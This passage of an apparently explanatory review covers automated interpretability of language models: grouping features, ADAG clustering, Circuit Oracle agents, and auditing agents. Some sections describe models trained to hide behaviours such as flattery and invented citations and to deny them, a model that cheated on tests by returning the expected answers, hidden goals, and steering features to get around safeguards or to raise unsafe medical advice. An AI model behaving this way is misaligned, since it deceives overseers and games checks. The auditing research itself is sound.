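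Suppose a chain runs from an input token through two features to the output, and each of its three links explains 80% of the input to the next node. Completeness is then 0.8, but Replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because the unexplained shares accumulate along the chain. Across five prompts, Birardi's groups averaged 0.54 for Replacement and 0.83 for Completeness, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the full graphs. So the groups keep most of the explained influence and make the graph much easier to read.

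However, these scores depend on which features a person or program keeps, not on how those features are grouped. Birardi grouped the same features in three ways and got nearly the same scores each time. In a separate comparison on one prompt, features grouped by the probe-based method peaked on the same word more consistently than features grouped by a standard similarity measure (0.425 against 0.183). But the probe-based method uses those peaks to form its groups, so this result has the same weakness as feature detection.

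A 2026 revision by Birardi and Gonçalo Paulo added a stronger test. They took questions asking for the capitals of the 49 states other than Texas, suppressed the features for the original state and amplified features from the Dallas graph. If the groups had captured the right parts, Gemma should have answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with groups a person had made for the same graph. When the researchers shuffled the names of the human groups, it never worked. Amplifying the 100 most influential features together, without any grouping, worked for six states.

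The groups' advantage over the ungrouped features is smaller than it looks, because the researchers tried seven combinations of groups for each state and counted a success if any worked, but had only one way to use the ungrouped set. Per combination, the success rates were 30% for the automatic groups, 26% for the human ones and 12% for the ungrouped features. The human groups also used far fewer features, amplifying an average of four per attempt, compared with 97 for the automatic groups.

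Other results from the same experiments show why suppression is weak evidence. In swaps between US states, random features removed the original answer in 83% of cases, almost as often as the labelled groups did (93%). But random features produced the intended new answer in only 5% of cases, compared with 31% for the labelled groups. Even a sensible group name could mislead. When the researchers tried to redirect a question about Vermont to Kansas, Gemma named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The Kansas group apparently contained features for cities in Kansas but not for its capital in particular.

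### Is this circuit analysis?

In both projects, another program had already found the features and calculated the connections between them. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping step ignores the edges and each feature's layer and position. Rewiring the graph without changing the labels or the influence ranking would therefore give GPT-5 mini no basis for different groups. This means a list of groups does no more to identify the mechanism than a list of labels does. GPT-5 mini did not contribute to the edges or the steering test, which can narrow down the possible mechanisms.

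Grouping is only part of what researchers do with a graph. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025) is a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. They asked whether three tasks could be automated: grouping supernodes, identifying the key pathways and validating circuits with interventions. Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini only for the first. They did not ask it to pick out a pathway or write an explanation, and they designed the steering test themselves, knowing which group should matter. The review also describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model calculates 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general, so a complete account of a circuit would have to combine many graphs.

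The pipeline is therefore best described as labelling groups of features. This is still harder than labelling one feature at a time, because GPT-5 mini has to select the distinctions that matter for the prompt, which sceptics had given as an example of human judgement. A small language model with detailed instructions can do this well for factual questions, but it could not for addition, where the labels provided little useful information. One possible remedy is to group features by their connections. *ADAG* (2026) does this by clustering features with similar attribution profiles.

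## Describing attribution graphs by causal effect: ADAG

*ADAG* (Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs, April 2026) groups neurons by their estimated causes and effects, then uses a language model to describe each group. This reverses the order of label-based grouping, which labels neurons before grouping them.

The pipeline comes from the same four researchers as the neuron study by Arora and colleagues, in which people still chose and grouped the neurons by hand. The researchers concluded that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needed automatic clustering and better automatic descriptions.

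### What a neuron depends on and what it changes

The pipeline starts by tracing the important neurons for each prompt in a set. It scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient:

score = a · ∂T/∂a,

where a is the activation and T is the sum of the raw scores that Llama gives to the five likeliest next tokens, before it turns them into probabilities. A neuron stays in the circuit if its score exceeds 0.5% of T. The gradients come from RelP, the method that uses linear stand-ins for the network's nonlinear operations.

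This score shows how much a neuron matters but not what it does. The next step computes the neuron's attribution profile, which consists of two lists for each prompt:

input attribution from token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token j = a · ∂yⱼ/∂a

Here xᵢ is the vector for token i of the prompt, and yⱼ is the raw score of a possible next token j. The first list estimates how much of the neuron's activation came from each prompt token. The second estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each possible next token. Suppose a neuron is active on the colon after "Answer". Its profile might show that the activation came mostly from "Dallas", several words earlier, and that the neuron raises the score of "Austin" and lowers that of "Oklahoma". A label based on the token where the neuron is active might mention only colons.

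The team calls this problem locality bias. Researchers usually describe a part by the tokens on which it is active and the tokens it would promote at that same position. They therefore assume that whatever matters about the part happens where it is active. To test this assumption, the team took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama and found the passages of web text that activated each neuron most. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, an increasing share of the input attribution went to text further back. Neurons can also affect predictions at later positions. In the lowest layer, the neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

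These measurements leave out the marker that opens every text. In later layers this marker receives most of the input attribution, probably because many attention heads attend to it by default. A late neuron's profile therefore covers less than half of its estimated causes. The gradients also treat attention patterns as fixed, as Anthropic's graphs do, so a profile misses any influence a neuron has on those patterns.

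A profile contains only estimates of causal effects. In *Matryoshka attribution*, a later paper with the same lead author, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn that gradients can be an unreliable approximation of an intervention's effects. Their alternative learns to rank a network's parts. At each training step, it picks a random number of parts to keep, replaces most of the signal from the rest with values from a contrasting prompt, and adjusts the ranking so that the kept parts preserve the original answer. It leads the MIB benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Scores can exceed 1 because a partial circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full network does. But the method learns one ranking for a whole task, so it would not directly supply the separate profiles *ADAG* needs for each prompt.

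### Clustering neurons with similar profiles

Two neurons belong together, on this approach, if they depend on the same words and have the same effects. The pipeline compares each pair of lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Let p be the similarity of two neurons' input attributions and q the similarity of their output contributions. The pipeline sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

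S = 2pq / (p + q).

If p or q is zero, so is S. The harmonic mean also stays low when only one of the two is high.

Take three invented neurons on the Dallas question, with only two input words and two possible answers:

| Neuron | Input from "capital" | Input from "Dallas" | Effect on "Austin" | Effect on "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0 | −5 |

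Each list has length 5 (for neuron A's inputs, √(3² + 4²) = 5), so a cosine similarity is the sum of the products divided by 25. For A and B, p is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/25 = 0.96 and q is (4 × 5 + 3 × 0)/25 = 0.80, which gives S = 0.87. Neurons A and C have identical inputs, so p is 1. But A raises "Texas" and C lowers it, so q is −0.6. The pipeline sets this to zero, which makes S 0. An ordinary average of 1 and −0.6 would be 0.2, which would make A and C seem slightly similar, although steering them together would partly cancel their effects.

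The pipeline averages S over all prompts in which both neurons are in the circuit. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as connection strengths in a network and divides the network where the connections are weak.

Nobody had defined what makes a good supernode, so the researchers chose three criteria. Neurons in a cluster should have similar roles, no cluster should be much larger than the others, and no cluster should mix neurons with opposed effects. With 64 clusters on the capital questions, the chosen method left essentially no pairs within a cluster whose effects were opposed on every answer, while three standard clustering methods left between 10% and 23%. The harmonic mean doesn't fully explain this result. Combining it with another version of the clustering step, which produced very unequal clusters, left 11.7% of pairs opposed, because two neurons with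 a similarity of zero can still end up in the same large cluster.

The clusters are not sharply separated. They scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means a typical neuron is about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to its own. The pipeline also puts every traced neuron into a cluster, even if it has no clear role. Patel and colleagues built their neuron graphs with the same code, but they let GPT-5 mini leave neurons out when it sorted the labels, and it left out most of them.

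### Machine descriptions against an expert's

A cluster gets two descriptions, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. A small Llama model trained for this job writes the input description from the prompts, with the most important words marked. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the output description from the prompts and a list of possible next tokens, with the cluster's effect on each token given on a scale from −10 to 10. The pipeline generates several candidates for each description, rates them by explainer-simulator scoring and keeps the best one. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two descriptions into a label of a few words.

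The researchers compared these descriptions with a human expert's descriptions of eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas circuit. The expert saw the same information as the models.

| Average correlation | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input descriptions | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output descriptions | 0.648 | 0.812 |

On inputs, the expert and the model each did better on four of the eight groups. The expert's four were "Texas" and the three groups that promote an answer, such as "say Austin". On outputs, the model did better on seven groups and tied on the eighth. Its largest leads were on "Dallas" and "state", where an expert may find it hard to summarise dozens of small effects on different answers.

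The comparison favours the model in several ways. Its score for each group is the best of 20 attempts, and in a separate test of input descriptions, going from 5 attempts to 20 raised scores substantially. The researchers used the same prompts to write the descriptions, choose the best one and report its score, so some of the chosen descriptions may have scored well by chance. The judge was also a language model, and for outputs it was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written the machine descriptions. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) makes the similar point that the pipeline uses better evidence for grouping but still relies on language models to write and score the labels. With only one expert and eight groups, the tie on inputs is more believable than the size of the lead on outputs.

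The final labels also look tidier than the descriptions behind them. The input description for the "Dallas Texas" cluster lists "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach" alongside Dallas, and the one for a North Carolina cluster begins with the meaningless string "mustacheardownloader". Labels can change too. One cluster is labeled "western state capitals" in one of the team's tables and "Montana capitals" in another.

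### Silencing the clusters

The team ran the whole pipeline on its set of capital questions, then set the neurons in one cluster at a time to zero. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, this fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" (possibly the start of "Oklahoma City") rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Most of the probability still went to state capitals, but more of it went to capitals of the wrong states.

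Silencing the cluster labelled "capital city first token" had the opposite result. Llama still identified the state but no longer gave its capital, answering "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Silencing the cluster had a similar effect on two other questions. On one, Llama answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". On the other, Llama already favoured "Georgia" over the correct answer, "Atlanta", and silencing the cluster raised the probability of "Georgia" to 96.5% and left "Atlanta" with almost none. This is good evidence that the cluster helps turn a state into its capital, because the effect is specific and repeats across prompts, and the program found the cluster without being told to look for such a step.

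Silencing most other clusters hardly changed the answer to the Dallas question. For 22 of the 25 clusters that the team tested, "Austin" stayed between 94% and 99%. One of these was labeled "not[southern capitals]", where "not" means that the cluster suppresses something. Silencing it raised "Austin" slightly to 98.4%, as expected from the label. But on the question about Atlanta, also a southern capital, silencing the same cluster lowered the correct answer to 26.6%, compared with about 34% when the team silenced clusters with no visible effect. According to the longer description, the cluster also suppresses the names of southern states, so silencing it probably helped "Georgia" more than "Atlanta". The short label omits the states, so a reader relying on it would predict the wrong change.

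The researchers also repeated the analysis on a larger model, Qwen3 32B. Silencing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1% on the Dallas question. The researchers describe it as a broad cluster for capitals, and that description fits the effect of the intervention much better than the label does. So the pipeline found an important group, but people had to correct the label.

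The clusters also lose one of the reasoning steps that made the Dallas question interesting. In the manual analyses, "Dallas" and "Texas" were separate groups, and an arrow from one to the other represented the first step. In Llama, the pipeline combined them into one "Dallas Texas" cluster. The way it measures similarity probably encourages this, because successive steps on the same path can have similar profiles. For example, a neuron that recognises Dallas and a later neuron that represents Texas can both depend on the word "Dallas" and both promote "Austin".

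The labels were more informative for addition than they had been for sorting text descriptions. The team traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and divided the neurons into 256 clusters. The tracing took about six hours on four GPUs. For 18 + 24, the circuit included clusters such as "sums near 42" and "correct even sums". These correspond to the many small rules of thumb that earlier researchers had found this model using for arithmetic. The method had an advantage here because the sums varied both numbers systematically.

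But silencing or doubling any one of these clusters never changed Llama's top answer, 42. The smaller effects were in the expected direction. Silencing a cluster labelled "correct even operand sums", for example, raised the odd answers 41 and 43 from almost nothing to 2.8% and 1.5%. The rules may be redundant, so that losing one makes little difference. Testing this would require silencing several clusters together and comparing the result with a prediction.

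The researchers also tested variants of a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give unsafe medical advice. Steering some clusters made the unsafe answers much more or much less common. This is stronger evidence than the capital questions that the pipeline can find parts that affect the model's behaviour, because there was no published circuit to copy. It is weaker evidence for the labels. Silencing one cluster whose label suggested caution made the unsafe answers disappear, although the label would lead a reader to expect more of them.

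### How much of the analysis is automatic

*ADAG* does more than label parts. It groups neurons by their estimated causes and effects, so the groups would change if the neurons influenced the output differently. *ADAG* reports that its results on capitals match the earlier manual analysis "without any human needed in the loop at all". That is accurate for running the pipeline on a given set of prompts, including locating, grouping and labelling.

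It is less accurate for the last two of the five steps. The pipeline produces a diagram of labelled clusters joined by weighted arrows, but no statement such as "Llama finds the state first and then its capital". A reader has to work that out from the diagram or already know it. The program can silence every cluster, but it does not predict the effect first. The simulator predicts gradient estimates, not the results of interventions, and the researchers themselves read the steering tables and judged that the outcomes fitted the labels. The pipeline therefore never revises a label after an intervention contradicts it.

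People also made several choices before and after the automatic part:

- They chose the dataset. The questions about capitals all have the same form, so the behaviour to explain was fixed in advance.
- They set the number of clusters by hand, at 64 for capitals, 256 for addition and 20 for medical advice. This number affects whether two steps of a mechanism appear separately.
- They decided what counts as a good cluster and picked the clustering method that best met those criteria.
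- They did the final reading, picking out the few clusters that mattered from dozens that did not.

Later work suggests that the choice of dataset is the easiest of these to remove. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without first choosing a task, though they also added 500,000 prompts aimed at behaviours known to involve few neurons. They listed the most influential neurons on each of ten million prompts and linked those that appeared together unusually often, which gave thousands of candidate groups.

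Their tests were also stricter than silencing alone. A group had to be necessary, meaning that silencing it substantially changed Llama's prediction. It also had to be sufficient, meaning that the prediction survived when the researchers silenced all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for a few that are among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. One group that passed makes Llama choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons, in six layers that contain 86,016 neurons in total. Removing any one of the six barely affected the prediction, but removing several disrupted it. Similar redundancy might explain the addition results.

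The groups still cover only part of what Llama does. They explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The search also produces a tested group of neurons but no description of what the group does, so a person or a model still has to write one.

*ADAG* argues that even if researchers fully reverse-engineered a network into clean units and interactions, people could not read the resulting formal description, and language models would be essential for translating it. It also mentions a second route, which is to train a language model to turn another model's internal activity directly into text.

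This view is plausible, but it gives language models a smaller role than the ambitious side of the dispute expects. A translator needs a mechanism that has already been worked out. In this pipeline, gradients and a clustering algorithm do nearly all of the causal analysis, and the language models only summarise the numbers they receive. They don't decide what to measure, and they can't request another experiment when a description fits badly. The results therefore show that much of circuit analysis can run without a person, but they provide little evidence about whether a language model can reason about a circuit.

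## Agents that query an attribution graph: Circuit Oracle

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) lets language models choose which part of an attribution graph to look at next, whereas in the pipelines for grouping features and neurons they only summarised or sorted the material they received. It uses a group of agents that run on existing language models without extra training. The agents receive a plain-language question about a network, explore the graph through tool calls (requests that a program carries out) and give an answer.

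### From a question to a path

One of the team's own questions is "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" A feature is spurious if it was correlated with the right answer in the training data but is a bad reason for giving that answer. Suppose a classifier sorts short biographies into nurses and professors, and nearly all the nurses in its training data were women. The classifier may have learned to answer "nurse" whenever a biography contains "she".

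The researchers specify each task with a skill, which is a written instruction plus the tools the task needs, such as one for steering transcoder features. They give the agents a new kind of task by writing a new skill, without changing the models.

On the biography question, an agent could start at the classifier's output and request the strongest incoming edges. Suppose 60% of the score for "nurse" comes from a feature labelled "female pronouns" and 25% from one labelled "hospitals". The agent could then request the edges into the pronoun feature and find that 90% of its input comes from the word "she", so 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the score comes from that word along this path. The agent would probably answer that a spurious feature drives the prediction. If it had the steering tool, it could check by setting the pronoun feature to zero and seeing whether the classifier's answer changed.

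The graph doesn't show which features are spurious, because that depends on what the classifier is for. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) presents an earlier method for removing unintended signals from a classifier, in which people decide which signals are unintended. A language model can probably make this decision in simple cases, since it requires general knowledge about jobs and gender more than insight into networks.

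### What the three tasks can show

Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks. In the first, the agents had to detect spurious features in the circuits behind probes, which are small classifiers that take another network's internal activity as input. In the second, they had to recover knowledge that a model had learned to hide. The third tested whether intervening on a model's internal features can get around its safeguards. On all three, the system did about as well as, or better than, task-specific methods that did not use the attribution graph.

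This is a good result for a general-purpose system, but it doesn't show that the graph was responsible. Circuit Oracle combines a graph, steering tools and language models that can plan several steps and apply general knowledge. Any of these could account for a high score. To find out which one does, researchers would need to run an ablation, removing one component and repeating the test. Comparing Circuit Oracle with specialised methods can't replace this, because those methods may differ from it in several ways at once. The most useful ablation would give the same agents the same labelled features but delete or shuffle the edges. If the agents did equally well, that would show they had been using the graph only as a list of labels.

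An agent could solve the hidden-knowledge task without following any of the graph's edges. The task uses "taboo" models, introduced in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), which are language models trained to describe a secret word without ever saying it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the descriptions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out a simple way to find the word in *Would this change your answer?* An investigator looks at which concepts are active just as the model starts its reply and picks out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. If the user has only asked for a hint and a feature for "moon" is active, the secret word is probably "moon".

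### Do interpretability tools help an investigating agent?

Other teams have compared the same agent with and without a given tool. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

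With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. A second language model wrote many different openings, and the target model continued them as plain text. This tool used none of the target's internals.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did less well. On the models easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The worst tool steered the model towards honesty and cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

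Sheshadri and colleagues call the underlying problem a "tool-to-agent gap", because a tool can bring up the right evidence without the agent using it well. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found active features about competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In a more successful case, features about AI governance helped the agent detect a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But two of the tools that only prompt the model led to success in 15 of 16 runs.

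None of these tools was an attribution graph, but Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) included one in *Pando*, using the *circuit-tracer* library. They trained 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as buying a car if it is red and was built after 2015. A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for a decision, a third to give a false reason, and the rest to give no reason. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with one other source of information about them, and had to predict the model's decisions on new cases.

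| What the agent received besides the ten decisions | Accuracy when models learned no reasons | Accuracy when they learned true reasons | Accuracy when they learned false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Circuit-tracing output | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| RelP scores | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Differences of a point or two are within the margin of error, so the circuit-tracing output gave no reliable benefit. RelP, the gradient method that *ADAG* also uses, did help. It gave the agent one score for each field of the input, such as colour or year, and these scores depended mostly on whether the field was part of the hidden rule. Scores from sparse autoencoders hardly depended on this. They mainly reflected the field and its value, or showed no pattern that Zhong and colleagues could identify. An agent can therefore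 benefit from causal information about a network if the information is in a usable form.

The circuit-tracing result may not apply directly to Circuit Oracle, for two reasons. The transcoders were ready-made for the original Gemma, so they may have missed part of what the models learned in the extra training. More importantly, the agent received the tracing output all at once. It could not request more edges or steer a feature, and Circuit Oracle depends on this kind of exploration.

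Zhong and colleagues also worked out how much a tool could help in principle. Let D be the decisions the agent has seen, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. For an ideal predictor,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about the new decision, beyond what the agent already has. If I is 0.02 (in natural units), the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the output only repeats what the agent already knows from the model's answers, I is zero and so is the possible gain. An agent with a tool may still beat a weaker method in that case, but only because it questioned the model better. The team calls this the "elicitation confounder", and the comparison between Circuit Oracle and its baselines could be subject to it. An ideal predictor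 would also never do worse with a tool, because it could ignore useless output. The false leads in *AuditBench* show that real agents don't always manage to.

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers returned by the function randomNum(max, min) when explaining some code. An agent found the cause by editing the prompt. The error appeared in 26 of 30 answers with the original parameter names, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them a and b. A full investigation like this costs about $1 to $2.

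The team used such experiments to test three tools that describe a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with up to five tool calls. None of the tools improved its predictions. The overall result was the same with two other predictor models, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

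The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but not that one led to the other. For one tool, a judge model found an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect. An attribution graph is meant to supply this link, and the researchers suggest that access to circuits may be necessary. Their result is evidence against relying on lists of active features, but it leaves open whether a graph would help. They did not allow steering or activation patching, because either would nearly amount to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict.

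Some results are more favourable. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025), interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to finding one model's hidden goal. A single agent found it in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The benefit can vary with what the agent is looking for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), agents investigated clinical models with planted biases. All three interpretability tools helped them find a racial bias, but steering made an age bias harder to find. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists making such tools clearly useful to agents as an open challenge.

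### Answering a question and explaining a mechanism

The randomNum finding is a good explanation of Gemma's error because it names a cause that an experiment confirmed. But nobody looked inside the model, and Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations concern behaviour, not internal computation. It is still unknown which features respond to the parameter names and how they override the arithmetic. A researcher could also answer the question about spurious features without looking inside the model, by replacing "she" with "he" in the biography and running the classifier again.

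Circuit Oracle can provide more than this, because a path through the graph shows some of the parts involved. But the first two tasks can be scored by whether the agents reach the right verdict or recover the secret word, and they can do either with an incomplete or even mistaken account of the mechanism.

In the biography example, "she" might activate a pronoun feature that directly raises the score for "nurse", or pronouns and first names might both activate a feature for the person's gender, which then raises the score. The correct answer to the team's question is "yes" in both cases, but steering would have different results. Suppressing the pronoun feature would remove the bias under the first mechanism, but under the second, a first name such as Maria could still raise the score for "nurse". To explain the mechanism, an agent would have to say which of the two the classifier uses and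 predict the result of steering before running the experiment.

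## An agent redoes six published circuit analyses

An agent can answer a question about a network correctly without understanding the mechanism. Published circuits allow a stricter check because the researchers who found them recorded what each part does. In March 2026, researchers described an agent that redid six of these analyses, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to choose the experiments. The agent received a list of the components in each circuit (attention heads and, in one case, whole MLP layers), so it did not have to find them. It labelled the components one at a time and tested its labels by intervention, and Claude then grouped the components that had the same role. The team compared the results with the published accounts and came to seriously doubt that kind of comparison.

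### The indirect-object circuit

The best known of the six circuits comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 Small handles a task that the MIB benchmark later adopted. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 should name the indirect object, "Mary", and it prefers this name to "John" 99.3% of the time. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes, and three of those classes do most of the work:

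- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before and record where.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads pay less attention to "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The evidence for the name movers is strong. On average, 59% of their attention goes to the indirect object. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

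But when the researchers switched off all the name movers, GPT-2's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over. The final circuit keeps 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. A deliberate search still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged skipping some checks for lack of time. The account is therefore a demanding but incomplete standard for judging an agent.

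### One cycle of the agent

The agent has three main tools. One shows which tokens a head attends to. Another, the logit lens, translates a component's output directly into the words it would promote. The third is activation patching, for which the agent writes its own contrasting prompts. In each cycle, the agent analyses the latest results, proposes two to five hypotheses, and designs experiments to decide between them, stating each experiment's purpose. It stops when it considers one hypothesis proven. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component.

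In one run the agent examined head 9 in layer 9, which Wang and colleagues had classified as a name mover. The first results showed that the head attended to the recipient, with weights between 0.81 and 0.87 in three examples, and strongly promoted the recipient's name. The agent proposed five explanations. The head might identify recipients, retrieve whichever person is not acting, track the first person mentioned, attend to a fixed position, or respond to the grammar of giving. To distinguish between them, the agent tried other verbs ("talked to", "listened to"), reversed the order of the names and added a third person. When it later replaced the people with companies, the head behaved differently.

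The agent concluded that the name mover head identifies the human recipient of an action by attending to whoever is not performing it. The agent ruled out several alternatives, and its conclusion describes the head's behaviour well. But as an explanation of the mechanism, it attributes the work of several heads to one. In the published circuit, earlier heads detect the repeated name and steer attention away from it, and the name mover copies the remaining name.

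Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift can help distinguish the two accounts. It should make little difference if the head looks for the person who isn't acting, but should cause errors if the circuit depends on detecting repeated names. Wang and colleagues had tried this, and GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The agent was instructed to find the role of a single component, so it had little reason to run this kind of experiment, which tests how the heads work together.

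Besides supplying the list of heads, people wrote the tools, chose the starting prompts and the token position to examine, and required the agent to use patching. They also explained in the instructions how to interpret patching results.

### Agreement with the experts

The six tasks involve four models, all of them old or small by current standards:

| Task | Model | What the model has to do | Components |
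|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | Name the person who receives something | 18 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | The same | 14 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | Complete a later year after "from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 12 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | Complete "Chief Executive Officer" and "CE" with "O" | 8 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | Recall the colour of one of several objects | 27 |
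| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | Recall which object is in a given box | 61 |

The team used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge how well the agent's descriptions matched the published roles. They also measured how often the agent put components in the same groups as the experts. By these measures, the agent seemed competitive with the human experts.

A much simpler system did about as well. It also used Claude Opus 4.1, but made a single pass over a fixed set of experimental results. The agent's thousands of extra experiments therefore brought no clear gain in agreement, possibly because the first results often contain most of the answer. For head 9 in layer 9, the attention weights and promoted words were enough to suggest a name mover, and the later experiments mainly ruled out alternatives. Ruling out alternatives does not increase agreement if the final description stays the same.

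This is a weakness of both the comparison and the agent. If one researcher reached a conclusion through careful tests and another reached it by a lucky guess, they would get the same score. The team considers the agent's ability to revise its hypotheses a key advantage over the single-pass system. That is plausible but unproven, because the team had no direct way to measure it.

### When the experts' answer is doubtful

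Agreement is also a poor measure if the published label is wrong or incomplete. When the team looked into the disagreements, they found some of the experts' labels hard to defend. One published "previous-token" head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that gave this head a different role would lose points, even if its description was more accurate.

The entity-tracking circuit has the same problem on a larger scale. Its published account puts 40 heads in a group called value fetchers, which are supposed to attend to the object in the box and copy it to the output. The team checked all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time, and the weakest did so in 2% of cases. Another head attended most to the correct object in 17% of cases, while its output favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66%. The label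 may still describe what the group does as a whole, but the comparison used it as an answer key for individual heads, and it is not reliable for that.

The test's reference list for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit has 18 heads in six groups but leaves out the eight backup name movers. An agent that studies one head at a time would probably have found these the hardest to explain, because their role becomes clear only when other heads fail.

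This difficulty affects both people and machines. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved that activation patching measures both the effect that passes through the component itself and an interaction that depends on the state of other components. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the interaction makes some heads look more important than they are and hides others completely. It also grows with the distance between the original activation and its replacement, so the agent's conclusion can depend on which contrasting prompt it writes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no general way to remove the interaction. They recommend measuring it, because when it is large, testing components one by one will miss part of the mechanism.

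When the agent and an expert disagree, the agent may therefore be wrong, the expert may be wrong, or each may have described part of what the attention head does.

### Could Claude already know the answer?

An agent that agrees with a published account may simply have read it. The team asked Claude, without web access or any experiments, what it knew about the indirect-object circuit. Claude named the paper and listed every head in five of the six groups by layer and number. Its only mistake in those groups was adding two heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately. It credited the work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers worked at Redwood Research.

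None of this was obvious from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. In one exception, the single-pass system described head 9 in layer 9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Neither system reproduced the published account perfectly, even though Claude could recite most of it on request.

A model can also guess how a circuit works without having memorised the answer. When asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said it did not recognise it, then suggested that early heads link each object to its box, middle heads store the link, and later heads find the box named in the question and retrieve the object. This is broadly similar to the published explanation. Language models have only a few sensible ways to solve simple tasks like these, so a knowledgeable guess can earn a good score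 with no evidence from the network.

To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, the team corrupted the results on the indirect-object task. They shuffled the values in each result and mixed them with the true ones:

reported result = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result.

The system receives the true values when α is 0 and only shuffled values when α is 1. If Claude were reciting the published circuit from memory, its score should hardly depend on α. But both systems' scores fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. The team concluded that memorisation alone could not explain the results.

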